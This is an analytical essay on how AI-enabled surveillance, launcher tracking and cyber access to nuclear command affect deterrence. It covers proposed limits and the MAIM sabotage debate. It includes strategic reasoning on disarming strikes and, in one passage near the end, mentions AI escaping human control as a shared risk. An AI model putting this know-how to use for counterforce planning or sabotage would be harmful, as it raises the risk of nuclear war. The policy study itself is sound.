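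Automation bias is well documented in other settings. In experiments that Horowitz cites, people using a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events when it failed to alert them, and followed its advice even when their training and other reliable information contradicted it. People without the aid did better. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down friendly aircraft after trusting a system that had misidentified them.

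The same mistake would be far more dangerous in a disarming strike. In the earlier example with 50 targets, a leader who believed the chance of destroying each one was 99 percent, when it was really 95 percent, would expect a 61 percent chance of destroying them all. The real chance would be 8 percent.

Horowitz expects states to be more cautious about using AI in their nuclear forces if they trust their second strike. A state that fears a disarming strike has more to gain from automated warning or launch, even if the system is unreliable. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted than the United States. They may not go that far, because leaders want control over their nuclear weapons and armed forces want equipment that works. AI could also help a cautious state by detecting launches sooner and giving its leaders more time to check an alarm.

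Operators who distrust a good warning system may ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm. Early excitement about AI is probably more dangerous than such distrust, because both rivals can believe the same exaggerated claim. One state may think its software has found all of its rival's launchers, and the rival may believe this too and prepare to launch its own missiles on warning of an attack.

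## Limits on surveillance and hacking that have been proposed

Rival governments could try to ease these fears by agreeing to limit surveillance and hacking. Most proposals for such agreements predate today's AI models and would restrict hacking, satellites or submarine hunting whether or not AI was involved.

### A pledge to stay out of nuclear command

Danzig (2014), in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, examined the risks of American dependence on insecure digital systems. According to Marks (2014), in *CNAS: Make cyber deals with Russia, China*, he wanted the United States, Russia and China to agree not to launch cyberattacks on one another's nuclear command systems. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology* explains his concern that doubts about the digital systems behind command and warning could undermine deterrence.

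A ban on attacks alone would still allow spying, and engineers who find an intruder often cannot tell which they are looking at. Levite and colleagues (2021), in a joint study by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, therefore considered a broader pledge between China and the United States. It would rule out any cyber intrusion into the core of the other side's NC3. They suggest three ways to settle what counts as the core:

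1. The two governments agree on a general description, which might cover command posts, warning satellites and radars, weapons, the links between them and their power supplies.
2. Each government gives the other a list of systems that are off limits.
3. Neither discloses anything in advance. A government that finds an intruder in a system it considers core tells the other, which must withdraw at once or give a reassuring explanation.

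A list gives hackers the clearest instructions, but it would also be a valuable target list if the pledge broke down. The third method keeps the systems secret, but the victim has to reveal that it caught the intruder. It also works poorly for AI hacking agents, because their operators could not tell them which systems to avoid.

A breach of the pledge would come to light only if the victim found the intrusion and blamed the right country. Levite and colleagues accept that it would be extremely difficult for either side to prove its own restraint or check the other's. The pledge would also make each discovered intrusion more alarming. Suppose that without a pledge, 90 of every 100 intrusions are for spying and 10 are to prepare for sabotage. If the pledge stopped nine-tenths of the spying but none of the preparation for sabotage, 19 intrusions would remain, and more than half would be to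 prepare for sabotage.

The Chinese participants generally welcomed the pledge. They thought it would reduce the pressure on China to enlarge its arsenal and raise its alert level, and they doubted that China could attack American NC3 as effectively as the United States could attack China's. Most of the American experts found the pledge inadvisable or impractical. They expected China to start any conflict, did not want to give up a way of stopping it from escalating, and doubted that Beijing would keep its word. *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* (Futter 2016) reported that American officials were considering cyberattacks on enemy missiles and command systems to supplement missile defence.

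The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, proposes a similar pledge for the United States and Russia in *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023). The proposals came out of unofficial talks between experts from the two countries in 2020 and 2021. The pledge would extend to companies that supply nuclear forces, and neither country could help anyone else break into them.

States would find it hardest to give up hacking for intelligence. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that states have reasons to penetrate a rival's NC3 for intelligence in peacetime and for counterforce in war. NTI replies that information stolen this way would probably not be decisive, so losing it would do little harm. Levite and colleagues consider it highly valuable, especially if it reveals that a rival is preparing to strike. Their case is stronger, because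 even a small chance of learning about a nuclear attack in advance matters a great deal to a government. However, satellites, intercepted signals and human spies would still give some warning, and discovering them, unlike discovering a hack, would not make engineers wonder whether their launch system still worked.

### Sanctuaries for missile submarines and launchers

In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Gottemoeller (2021) proposes that nuclear powers respond together to the loss of concealment. Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START and later NATO's deputy secretary general, expects better sensors and data analysis to expose the second-strike forces of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France at roughly the same time, in 20 to 25 years. All five would then share an interest in keeping one another's forces survivable.

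She outlines three paths for negotiation. Governments could declare second-strike forces a sanctuary and promise not to target them. They could make those forces more predictable by exchanging information, setting up secure links between leaders, and extending the legal protection of treaty-monitoring satellites to newer sensors. Or they could limit particular technologies and weapons, partly to make the promise of sanctuary more believable.

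A promise not to target mobile launchers would be almost impossible to check. A target list is a computer file, and a state could keep collecting launcher positions for a conventional war and add them to its nuclear plans within minutes.

At sea, a sanctuary could be an area that foreign attack submarines and underwater drones may not enter. The Soviet Union proposed such zones during the Cold War, but the United States never agreed to one. Any foreign submarine inside a zone would be in violation, so the defender would not have to work out which kind of boat it was hunting, as it would under a general promise. The defender's seabed sensors might detect the intruder, but proving this publicly would reveal how well the sensors worked.

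A country that violated a submarine sanctuary would also know where to search. In Stefanick's example, ten attack submarines had about a 10 percent chance of finding five missile submarines in separate patrol areas within 60 days. If the five missile submarines shared a sanctuary the size of one of those areas, the chance would rise to 96 percent. The calculation leaves out the defender's ships and sensors, which would fill the sanctuary, but the sanctuary would still have to be large to be safe.

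A limit on trailing might require attack submarines to stay at least 20 kilometres from any missile submarine. A navy could reliably obey this rule only if it knew where the missile submarines were, which their owner wants to hide. The rule would work best near ports, where both sides know when a boat is leaving.

Russia and China would gain most from submarine sanctuaries because they keep their missile submarines close to home. The United States would have to stay out of waters where it expects to hunt attack submarines, and China could shelter its attack submarines in the same zone as its missile submarines. American missile submarines would gain little because they patrol tens of millions of square kilometres, an area no one would close. Washington and Beijing could not settle a zone in the South China Sea by themselves, because other countries also use the sea and claim parts of it.

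### Caps on satellites and interceptors

Pimpale suggests that a treaty could cap satellite constellations, missile interceptors or the computing power that armed forces use for research. Satellites are the easiest of these to count because other countries can see their launches and track their orbits.

The number of satellites a country owns only partly determines how well it can search for nuclear forces. If a treaty allowed each country 20 radar satellites, one country's satellites would pass over North Korea every 29 minutes, based on the averages in Lieber and Press's study. Three allies that pooled their satellites could cut the gap to less than ten minutes without breaking the treaty. A government could also buy images from companies, unless the cap covered commercial satellites that map floods and track ships. Faster image analysis would further improve the search without adding satellites.

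A cap on interceptors would be more useful because interceptors have no civilian purpose and a state needs large numbers of them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences for 30 years. Inspectors could count interceptors in silos, but those in orbit might be hard to tell from other satellites. The United States would have to give up much of Golden Dome, while China and Russia would need fewer missiles to be sure that some would get through American defences.

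A cap on computing power for military research would be the hardest limit to check, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is used to design interceptors or airliners.

### Separating nuclear from conventional communications

If nuclear and conventional forces used separate communications, an enemy could disrupt a conventional war effort without cutting links to nuclear forces. NTI recommends that the United States and Russia consider separating them as they modernise, and that they reduce nuclear forces' dependence on civilian infrastructure and on satellite navigation systems such as GPS. It acknowledges that complete separation would be expensive and that the boundary between nuclear and conventional systems is hard to define.

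Either country could start without the other's consent, but an enemy can spare nuclear networks only if it knows which networks are nuclear. Identifying those networks would also help the enemy plan an attack on them.

Separation can leave a nuclear force with fewer ways to receive orders. An attacker with an even chance of disabling each channel would cut off a force with two channels 25 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for a force with four. Engineers could avoid this loss of channels by building new dedicated ones, which is one reason separation is expensive.

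Acton and colleagues expect both China and Russia to resist. China would lose some protection for its conventional forces, and the branch that operates its land-based missiles would find the reorganisation difficult. Russia's main obstacle is money. Acton and colleagues also find little evidence that the United States has fully taken the danger into account when buying equipment or planning for war.

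### Other measures from Acton, Li and Zhao

The same 2018 paper offers several proposals for governments to study before formal talks become possible. The first three in the table are for the United States and Russia, and the last two are for the United States and China.

| Measure | Purpose | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Count intercontinental gliders under the limits of a treaty that replaces New START | Stop either side from building enough to threaten the other's deterrent | No replacement exists |
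| Give notice and an explanation before massing ships or aircraft with cruise missiles within range of the other's strategic targets | Prevent alarm over a deployment aimed at a third country | Commanders lose surprise |
| Ban the testing and deployment of dedicated anti-satellite weapons | Protect warning and communications satellites | Missile interceptors can also destroy satellites |
| Disclose more about plans for hypersonic weapons | Reduce guesswork about future threats | Both sides value secrecy |
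| Issue a joint statement on the risks of non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command | Make leaders more cautious in a war | It would not bind anyone |

A ban on anti-satellite weapons could protect nuclear warning satellites while leaving Russia and China some means of attacking the imaging satellites that track their mobile missile launchers. Protecting those imaging satellites too could make the launchers more vulnerable. Acton and colleagues point out that the most important warning and communications satellites are mostly in very high orbits, where dedicated weapons probably threaten them much more than missile interceptors do. Imaging satellites fly much lower.

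Levite and colleagues suggest a related promise not to attack satellites that are especially important to NC3. The promise could ban all attacks or only the most dangerous ones, for example by forbidding false signals, which could cause a false alarm, but allowing jamming. If it covered all strategic satellites, neither side would have to say which ones served its nuclear forces. A country would usually notice at once if its satellite were physically destroyed, but it might mistake hacking for a malfunction.

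### Guarantees built into AI chips

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose using AI chips to verify promises about how the chips are used. Each chip would come with a security processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could confirm facts about the chip's work, such as how much computing went into training a model, without revealing everything else. It could also block forbidden work. Rival countries might design the processor together, or each might supply one of two processors whose outputs had to match.

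One use would be what they call a sovereignty guarantee, in which a state shows that its AI work will not undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. They consider this extremely hard to verify. A treaty could name known dangers such as advanced missile defence, but checking for unknown ones would require monitoring a country's entire research system. They think such monitoring may become less far-fetched if AI running on these chips eventually does most of the research.

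To detect tampering, Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a government had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one. If it had tampered with only ten, the chance would be 1 percent. Aarne and Petrie also propose other checks, including factory cameras and chip tracking, but note that stealing a powerful model might require only one compromised device.

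A chip cannot easily identify the purpose of its calculations. Aarne and Petrie doubt that it could detect even whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying parcels or bombs. Either a road agency or someone hunting for missiles could use software that finds long lorries in radar images. The system would also cover only the most powerful chips, which launcher-recognition software may not need. The Missouri team's network, for example, dates from 2017, when chips were far less powerful than today's.

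The guarantee is therefore better suited to limiting AI's overall growth than to stopping a particular military use. Aarne and Petrie call these broader promises balance-of-power guarantees. Under them, states might cap the computing power they use to train models, share their best models, or give one another a veto over large projects. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer the narrower sovereignty guarantee, which would let them keep their lead. Lagging states may reject it because they could be too far behind to bargain by the time a new threat to their deterrent appeared. Aarne and Petrie describe both kinds of guarantee as radical and speculative.

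### Why the leading side might refuse

Pimpale argues that a leading state has no incentive to sign a treaty that benefits only its rival, and that past arms control worked only when both sides made similar sacrifices. This objection applies to most of the proposals above, because the United States leads in satellites, submarine hunting and missile defence and so would usually give up more than China or Russia.

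Some Americans reject the aim of the proposed limits as well as their terms. In the Heritage Foundation paper *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, Peters (2026) argues that mutual vulnerability no longer makes sense when any two of the three powers could combine to gain first-strike superiority over the third. He favours missile defence and offensive strike options. A government that agreed with him would see no purpose in conceding a sanctuary for Chinese or Russian missiles.

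Gottemoeller answers that the American lead will probably not last. China is close behind and Russia has the expertise to compete, so the United States may one day need the protection that limits would now give its rivals. The argument is stronger for satellite tracking of launchers than for submarine detection. If Sanchez and Stefanick are right about the limits of detection, American submarines will stay hidden long after Chinese launchers have become easier to find, so the two countries will not become vulnerable at the same time.

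A trade gives the leader a more immediate reason to sign. One suggestion is that China needs 100 more surviving missiles than the United States has interceptors. If 30 percent of China's missiles survived a first strike, an increase from 44 American interceptors to 200 would raise the total China needs before the strike from 480 missiles to 1,000. China might therefore accept a cap on its missiles in exchange for an American cap on interceptors. Unlike a promise about software, both caps would cover objects that inspectors can count.

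### What followed the end of New START

*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China. Six months after the treaty expired, Kommersant's source said there was no dialogue on the subject. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reports that Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in September that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time.

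Wider diplomacy also failed in 2026, when the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* reports that the five nuclear powers in the treaty had forced the removal of any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations. Negotiators also dropped a passage on AI in nuclear command, which only Russia had opposed in earlier drafts (InDepthNews).

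In November, the Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that Russia, China and the United States were discussing a commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. Their leaders then met in Shenzhen. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought (Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026). The American ambassador to NATO said that a treaty among all the nuclear powers was possible (RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений*, 2026). But Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) describes China as resisting a three-way treaty because its arsenal is smaller.

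Presidents Biden and Xi stated in 2024 that humans should control nuclear use. Commitments like this restrict AI in a country's own nuclear arsenal, so a country could keep one and still use AI to track a rival's launchers or break into the rival's command system. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) proposes that military officials report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and that governments discuss automatic "firebreaks" to block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. If the firebreaks also covered conventional targeting and hacking, they could address some of the dangers to a rival's forces.

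Even a modest agreement can fail over details. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to set up a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share data on missile launches to catch false alarms. According to NTI, disputes over taxes and legal liability, along with Russian concern about missile defence, kept the centre from producing any results.

### Steps a government can take alone

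States can take some precautions without a treaty or inspectors. Perkovich and Levite (2021), in *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, argue that China and the United States need not wait for each other, because each would lower its own risk of accidental war by taking precautions first. Acton likewise considers unilateral restraint in risky cyber operations workable in the short term.

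The most practical step is to change who approves these operations. NTI recommends that any cyber operation that could disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent require approval from the same officials who can order the use of nuclear weapons. Levite and colleagues add that technical, intelligence and legal specialists should first assess the risks, including what would happen if the target discovered the operation. A government can do both in secret. It might still approve such an operation, but a junior commander could no longer start a nuclear crisis by treating one as routine spying.

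Governments can also make their own forces less sensitive to an intrusion or a false alarm. In 2021 the US Congress required a "fail-safe" review of American nuclear weapons, command and warning systems, an idea NTI had promoted. The Deep Cuts Commission's *"Hacking" Away at Risks Arising at the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* recommends replacing launching under attack with "deciding under attack", which would let leaders choose a response without firing immediately. This change is easier for a country with hidden submarines than for one that depends on silos. CNAS (2025) recommends using AI to make computer networks and satellites more resilient, so that rivals have less to gain from attacking them.

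The weakness of one-sided restraint is that the other side may not know about it. If the United States quietly stopped spying inside Chinese NC3, Beijing might keep building missiles in response to a threat that no longer existed. The United States would still benefit, because there would be no American intrusion for Chinese engineers to discover during a crisis.

Few of these steps would restrict surveillance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 60 specialists, records a similar division. Some participants called it unacceptable to compromise nuclear command or its fail-safes, but participants agreed that the risks of AI-enabled intelligence and surveillance could be reduced without giving up its benefits. They were mainly discussing AI in a country's own nuclear forces, and a Chinese missile commander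 whose launchers are under surveillance might disagree about which uses are acceptable.

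## Whether these uses can count as tolerated

Tolerating a rival's AI activity means leaving it unpunished, though a state may still protest, hide its launchers or build more missiles. Which activities states should tolerate became a practical question in March 2025, when Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that no major power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and that rivals would disable the project before it succeeded by hacking it, damaging its power supply or, at worst, bombing its data centres.

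They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

### What the proposal covers and what it leaves alone

Threats to nuclear forces are part of the case for sabotage. In a passage on "superweapons", Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could find mobile launchers and make the ocean transparent, exposing missile submarines.

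They are less specific about which uses of AI rivals should tolerate. They want states to distinguish destabilising AI projects from acceptable use, but their example of acceptable use is a data centre that runs consumer services. They also urge the United States to use AI in military command and offensive hacking. They do not say whether surveillance of nuclear forces is destabilising or acceptable.

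In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks doubted that AI able to help make biological weapons would lead one superpower to sabotage another, because both would want to keep it from terrorists. He thought some cyber capabilities might lead to sabotage, and that AI that reveals submarines and mobile launchers could be more destabilising. He said rivals could safely keep competing in robotics, AI chips and drones. However, drones can also help track submarines and check suspected launchers.

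### Where critics and later versions draw the line

In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose a clearer threshold they call intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. They think this is the most plausible way for one state to leap far ahead. They also think it would take months or years, which would give rivals time to respond.

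*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this threshold comes too late. The threshold would allow AI that writes software on its own, which might be only a short step from a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. A state could also approach the threshold in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic called salami slicing. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres.

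The technical evidence suggests that neither threshold would cover most of the uses that worry nuclear planners. The Missouri team's 2017 network needed neither autonomous AI research nor today's largest data centres. Software that recognises launchers or submarine noise could keep running after a rival sabotaged its owner's biggest training project. Under a strict reading of either proposal, states would therefore tolerate activities that Hendrycks himself considers especially destabilising.

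Critics also disagree about whether the line has to be clear. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues that MAD works partly because a nuclear attack is an unmistakable event. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, agrees that AI development has no such event but thinks ambiguity can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is probably more cautious than if it expected no response. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival would learn from early, limited sabotage that it had gone too far.

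Ambiguity works less well for surveillance of nuclear forces, because tracking software's performance is harder to observe than an aircraft crossing a border. As the earlier example with 50 targets showed, a small rise in the chance of destroying each one can turn an almost hopeless disarming strike into a likely success. Most of the danger could therefore come from a few late improvements that the rival could not measure.

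In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Vaynman and Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so checking a ban would expose too many secrets. They propose instead that a "cartel" of leading states and companies make military AI easier to recognise by requiring it to carry watermarks or run on distinct hardware. This might work for drones and other equipment that inspectors can examine, but it would do little about an intelligence agency that runs ordinary mapping software on pictures of missile garrisons.

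### Five cases

The table applies the question to five activities. The discussion of MAIM does not cover submarine trailing, bastion sensors or lasting access to a rival's NC3 in any detail, so the entries on these are inferences from the evidence in earlier sections. All the judgements about whether an activity can be bounded are also inferences from that evidence.

| Activity | Ordinary use | Counterforce use | What the rival can observe | Can it be bounded? |
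|---|---|---|---|---|
| General image analysis | Mapping floods, tracking shipping, noticing military build-ups | Mapping silos, garrisons and patrol routes | Satellites and commercial products, but not what analysts search for | Hardly, because civilian and military users need the same software |
| Continuous tracking of launchers | Warning of dispersal, defending bases against conventional missiles | Supplying current positions for a strike | Satellite numbers and nearby drones, but not how often the software loses a launcher | Partly, by limiting sensors and keeping weapons at a distance |
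| Trailing submarines | Protecting ships, learning a rival's habits | Sinking missile submarines on order | Sometimes the follower, often nothing | Partly, near ports or in agreed zones |
| Sensors guarding one's own bastion | Finding intruding attack submarines | Little directly, though recordings may help hunts elsewhere | Cable-laying and some equipment, but not full performance | Fairly well, by location |
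| Lasting access to a rival's NC3 | Reading messages for warning of an attack | Blocking or delaying launch orders | Nothing until engineers find the intruder, then code of uncertain purpose | Easily in words, but hardly anyone could check |

The ease of writing a rule is a poor guide to how dangerous the activity is. "Stay out of nuclear command" is a simpler rule than any limit on image analysis, but a state could break it for years without being caught. Bastion sensors are the easiest to confine because they sit on a particular stretch of seabed, and they are also the least threatening.

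### Why a state might accept them

Governments have spied on one another's nuclear forces throughout the nuclear age. When American submarines trailed Soviet missile submarines, the Soviet Union built quieter boats and kept them in bastions rather than going to war. Hendrycks and Khoja regard espionage, and even preparing cyberattacks, as what intelligence agencies and cyber commands normally do when little is at stake. They are writing about AI projects, but the same agencies also watch nuclear forces. MAIM depends on this tolerance, because a state must be able to spy on a dangerous project before it can sabotage it.

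Surveillance can also calm a crisis. According to ScienceBlog's report on a RAND paper about AI and nuclear war, more accurate intelligence could strengthen stability under favourable conditions. In the earlier example of a warning system with rare false alarms, leaders in a crisis were about 99 percent sure that an alarm was real. If satellites showed the rival's launchers parked and its bombers unarmed, they might lower their estimate of the chance of an attack that day from one in 100 to one in 10,000. The same alarm would then have only about a 50 percent chance of being real, and they would have good reason to wait.

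The watched state can also protect itself. Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, shares Lalwani and Winter-Levy's doubt that advanced AI would make a disarming strike reliable against a well-prepared nuclear power. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that nuclear weapons are old, simple technology and are not connected to networks through which they could be hacked directly. They are less sure about the systems that transmit launch orders.

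Punishment could also do more harm than the surveillance. To stop a rival from tracking its launchers, a state would have to disable satellites, ground stations or computers, some of which might also be used to warn of nuclear attack. Such sabotage would make the state safer only if it removed more risk of nuclear war than it created. Suppose, for illustration, that the tracking adds one percentage point to the chance of a nuclear first strike over ten years, and sabotage would remove half of that. Sabotage would then make the state less safe if it had more than a 0.5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war itself.

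### Why a state might refuse

A map of an adversary's launchers can reassure the state that holds it, but it also serves as a target list. According to Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND paper, an American project in the 1980s called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans. In a crisis, the most reassuring picture would show every launcher parked in its garrison, which is also where the force is easiest to destroy.

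The long acceptance of spying is weaker evidence than it appears that states tolerate these uses of AI. A Cold War photograph of a missile base might reach an analyst days later, when any launcher that had left could be anywhere. States learned to live with this, but nothing obliges them to accept a system that tracks the same launchers minute by minute. They have not accepted all intelligence collection at sea either. In 2016, China seized an American underwater drone.

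Promises about intent do not solve the problem. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Delaney considers a stronger commitment, in which the United States forbids its AI models, in their governing instructions, to help overthrow foreign governments. A government could similarly forbid its models to track nuclear launchers. But a rival would have to trust that the instruction also covered secret military systems and that nobody would remove it during a war.

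The weaker side therefore has to guess what the sensors and software could do under a different leader or in a worse crisis. RAND (2018) concluded from a series of expert workshops that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can actually do. Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, similarly argues that fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if the disarming strike were technically impossible.

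Countermeasures are not always a safe alternative to punishment either. Netting and decoys endanger nobody, but a government that fears hacking of its command system and feels unable to punish it might delegate or automate the decision to launch. Goldstein and Salib describe a "dead hand" that fires the arsenal automatically unless someone sends a coded cancellation at regular intervals. An intruder who blocked messages to prevent a retaliatory strike could then trigger a launch, and so could a broken transmitter.

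### Scale, persistence and the link to weapons

An intermediate view is that toleration should depend on how much of a rival's force an activity covers, how long it keeps each weapon in sight, and how directly it is linked to a means of destroying or disabling that weapon. This view is inferred from how a disarming strike works, and the writers on MAIM do not defend it in this form. It is appealing because intelligence gathering and counterforce require different things from a surveillance system.

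Surveillance for warning differs most clearly from surveillance for targeting in its persistence, because a state that wanted only warning could do without continuous tracking. Pictures taken every six hours would give useful warning that a missile brigade had left its garrison, but they would be almost useless for attacking launchers on the move. By the barrage formula, with 100-kiloton warheads and a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour, an attack based on a six-hour-old position would take more than 8,000 warheads. It would take about 230 if the position were one hour old, and about 15 if it were 15 minutes old.

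**General image analysis** covers large areas, but usually with gaps, and its results mostly go to analysts and civilian users. A rival has good reason to tolerate it, partly because punishing it would mean attacking an ordinary industry. The exception is a rival whose force never leaves its garrisons, because even an old picture shows where to aim. That rival can solve the problem more safely by keeping some launchers on patrol than by attacking satellites.

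Continuous tracking of launchers is the hardest case. It covers much of the force and keeps positions current, so whether it is tolerable depends mostly on what the tracker could fire and how quickly. Tracking would be much more alarming if armed drones were waiting near the patrol areas than if the same satellite data went only to a distant office. But a state that tracks launchers to protect its ships from conventional missiles needs fast weapons close by, and some of those launchers may carry nuclear missiles. The state could not separate its tracking from those weapons without giving up the defense of its ships.

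An attack submarine trailing a missile submarine carries both the sensor and the weapon, so the link between them is as short as it can be. Whether a country tolerates the trailing then depends mostly on how much of its force is affected, and a nuclear power with a small force may find intolerable what a larger one would accept. Russia could lose track of what was happening to one boat and still have others, so it would probably tolerate an occasional trail, as it did in the Cold War. China may have only one or two missile submarines at sea, so the same number of American boats could threaten its entire patrol.

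Sensors guarding a bastion operate constantly and can direct attacks on intruders, but they mainly threaten attack submarines and help the owner's missile submarines survive. A rival that wants to limit damage in a nuclear war loses some of its ability to destroy those missile submarines, but it keeps its own second strike, so it has little reason to punish the owner. It would have more reason if the network spread into waters where foreign missile submarines patrol, or to the approaches to their ports.

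Lasting access to NC3 fails on all three counts. One flaw could affect many weapons, the access may last for years, and an intruder who can read a network may be able to use the same opening to disable it. The victim cannot punish an intrusion it has not found, but a government planning one should expect that, if it is discovered, the victim will treat it as preparation for a disarming strike. Expelling the intruder, repairing the network and complaining privately would be safer than a counter-attack, particularly while the victim is unsure who was responsible.

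A rival can see only part of the information these tests require. It can count satellites and notice drones, but persistence depends on how well software joins separate sightings, and a government can connect a database to its weapons without building anything visible. The tests are more useful to the state doing the watching, which knows the answers. That state can collect less often, avoid tracking the whole of a small submarine force, or keep strike weapons away from nuclear patrol areas, though this restraint will reassure a rival only to the extent that the rival can see it.

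Any of these judgements could change in a crisis. A government that tolerated satellites overhead for years in peacetime might attack them once it had dispersed its launchers and thought war was close, or in the first days of a war.

### Sabotage depends on the forces that AI may expose

Suppose China damages an American data centre to stop the United States from building superintelligence. Washington might hold back from a much larger attack in response, partly because China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. China's threat to sabotage American AI therefore depends partly on its second-strike capability. If China has tolerated American systems that find its launchers and enter its command networks, that capability may be weaker when China needs it to deter a larger American attack.

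This argument is an inference, but it builds on the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, which presents MAIM as an additional shared vulnerability alongside MAD, not a replacement for it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that the comparison gets MAD backwards. Nuclear peace rested on each side's inability to gain from striking first, in his view, whereas MAIM makes a constant threat of pre-emptive attack part of the system.

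Delaney's estimates can illustrate this dependence. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then take sabotage far enough to delay the project by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen. Suppose better tracking made China's second strike doubtful. The first estimate might rise from 70 to 90 percent, because Delaney sees nuclear deterrence as the main reason to doubt that China would be left powerless. That would give China more reason to sabotage the project, but if the chance that the United States would back down fell from 60 to 30 percent, the combined chance would still drop to about 16 percent.

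A state that expects its deterrent to weaken may also prefer to attack the tracking system, or the AI project behind it, while it can still retaliate. Brundage, a third contributor to the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, warns that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent. Tolerating the same activity can therefore become more dangerous over time, because each improvement in tracking makes later resistance look harder.

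Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this by describing MAIM as pre-emption, comparable to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and arguing that it works even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. A hidden cyberattack depends less on nuclear protection because the victim may not know whom to punish, but an open missile strike depends on it heavily. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and that this would be dangerously unstable. So the better companies protect their AI projects, the more this kind of deterrence relies on the saboteur's own second strike.

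A rule that tolerated surveillance of nuclear forces but punished bids for superintelligence would also be easier for the United States to enforce than for China. The United States has quiet submarines, so it could threaten Chinese AI projects without worrying much about its own deterrent. China would have to worry more if it threatened American projects, because its nuclear forces are easier to find.

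MIRI identifies a different circularity in the original proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but the threat is credible only if a state can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it may need the inspections to do that. Enforcing a limit on launcher tracking would raise the same problem, because the rival would have to open its most secret intelligence systems before anyone could show that it had broken the rule.

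*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the rivalry between the United States and China. In the simplest version, both countries' economies grow fastest if they cooperate rather than sabotage each other, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding new "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes more attractive when the model includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse or AI that escapes human control. These results depend on how much each side values the outcomes, but they show why a promise of toleration might not hold by itself.

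Mazarr would replace threats with formal promises not to attack each other's AI projects, backed by efforts to make both countries harder to harm. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Applied to nuclear forces, the same approach would favour frequent patrols, better decoys and more varied communications over attacks on whoever is watching. A state that did not rely on sabotage could also tolerate more surveillance without weakening its own threats.

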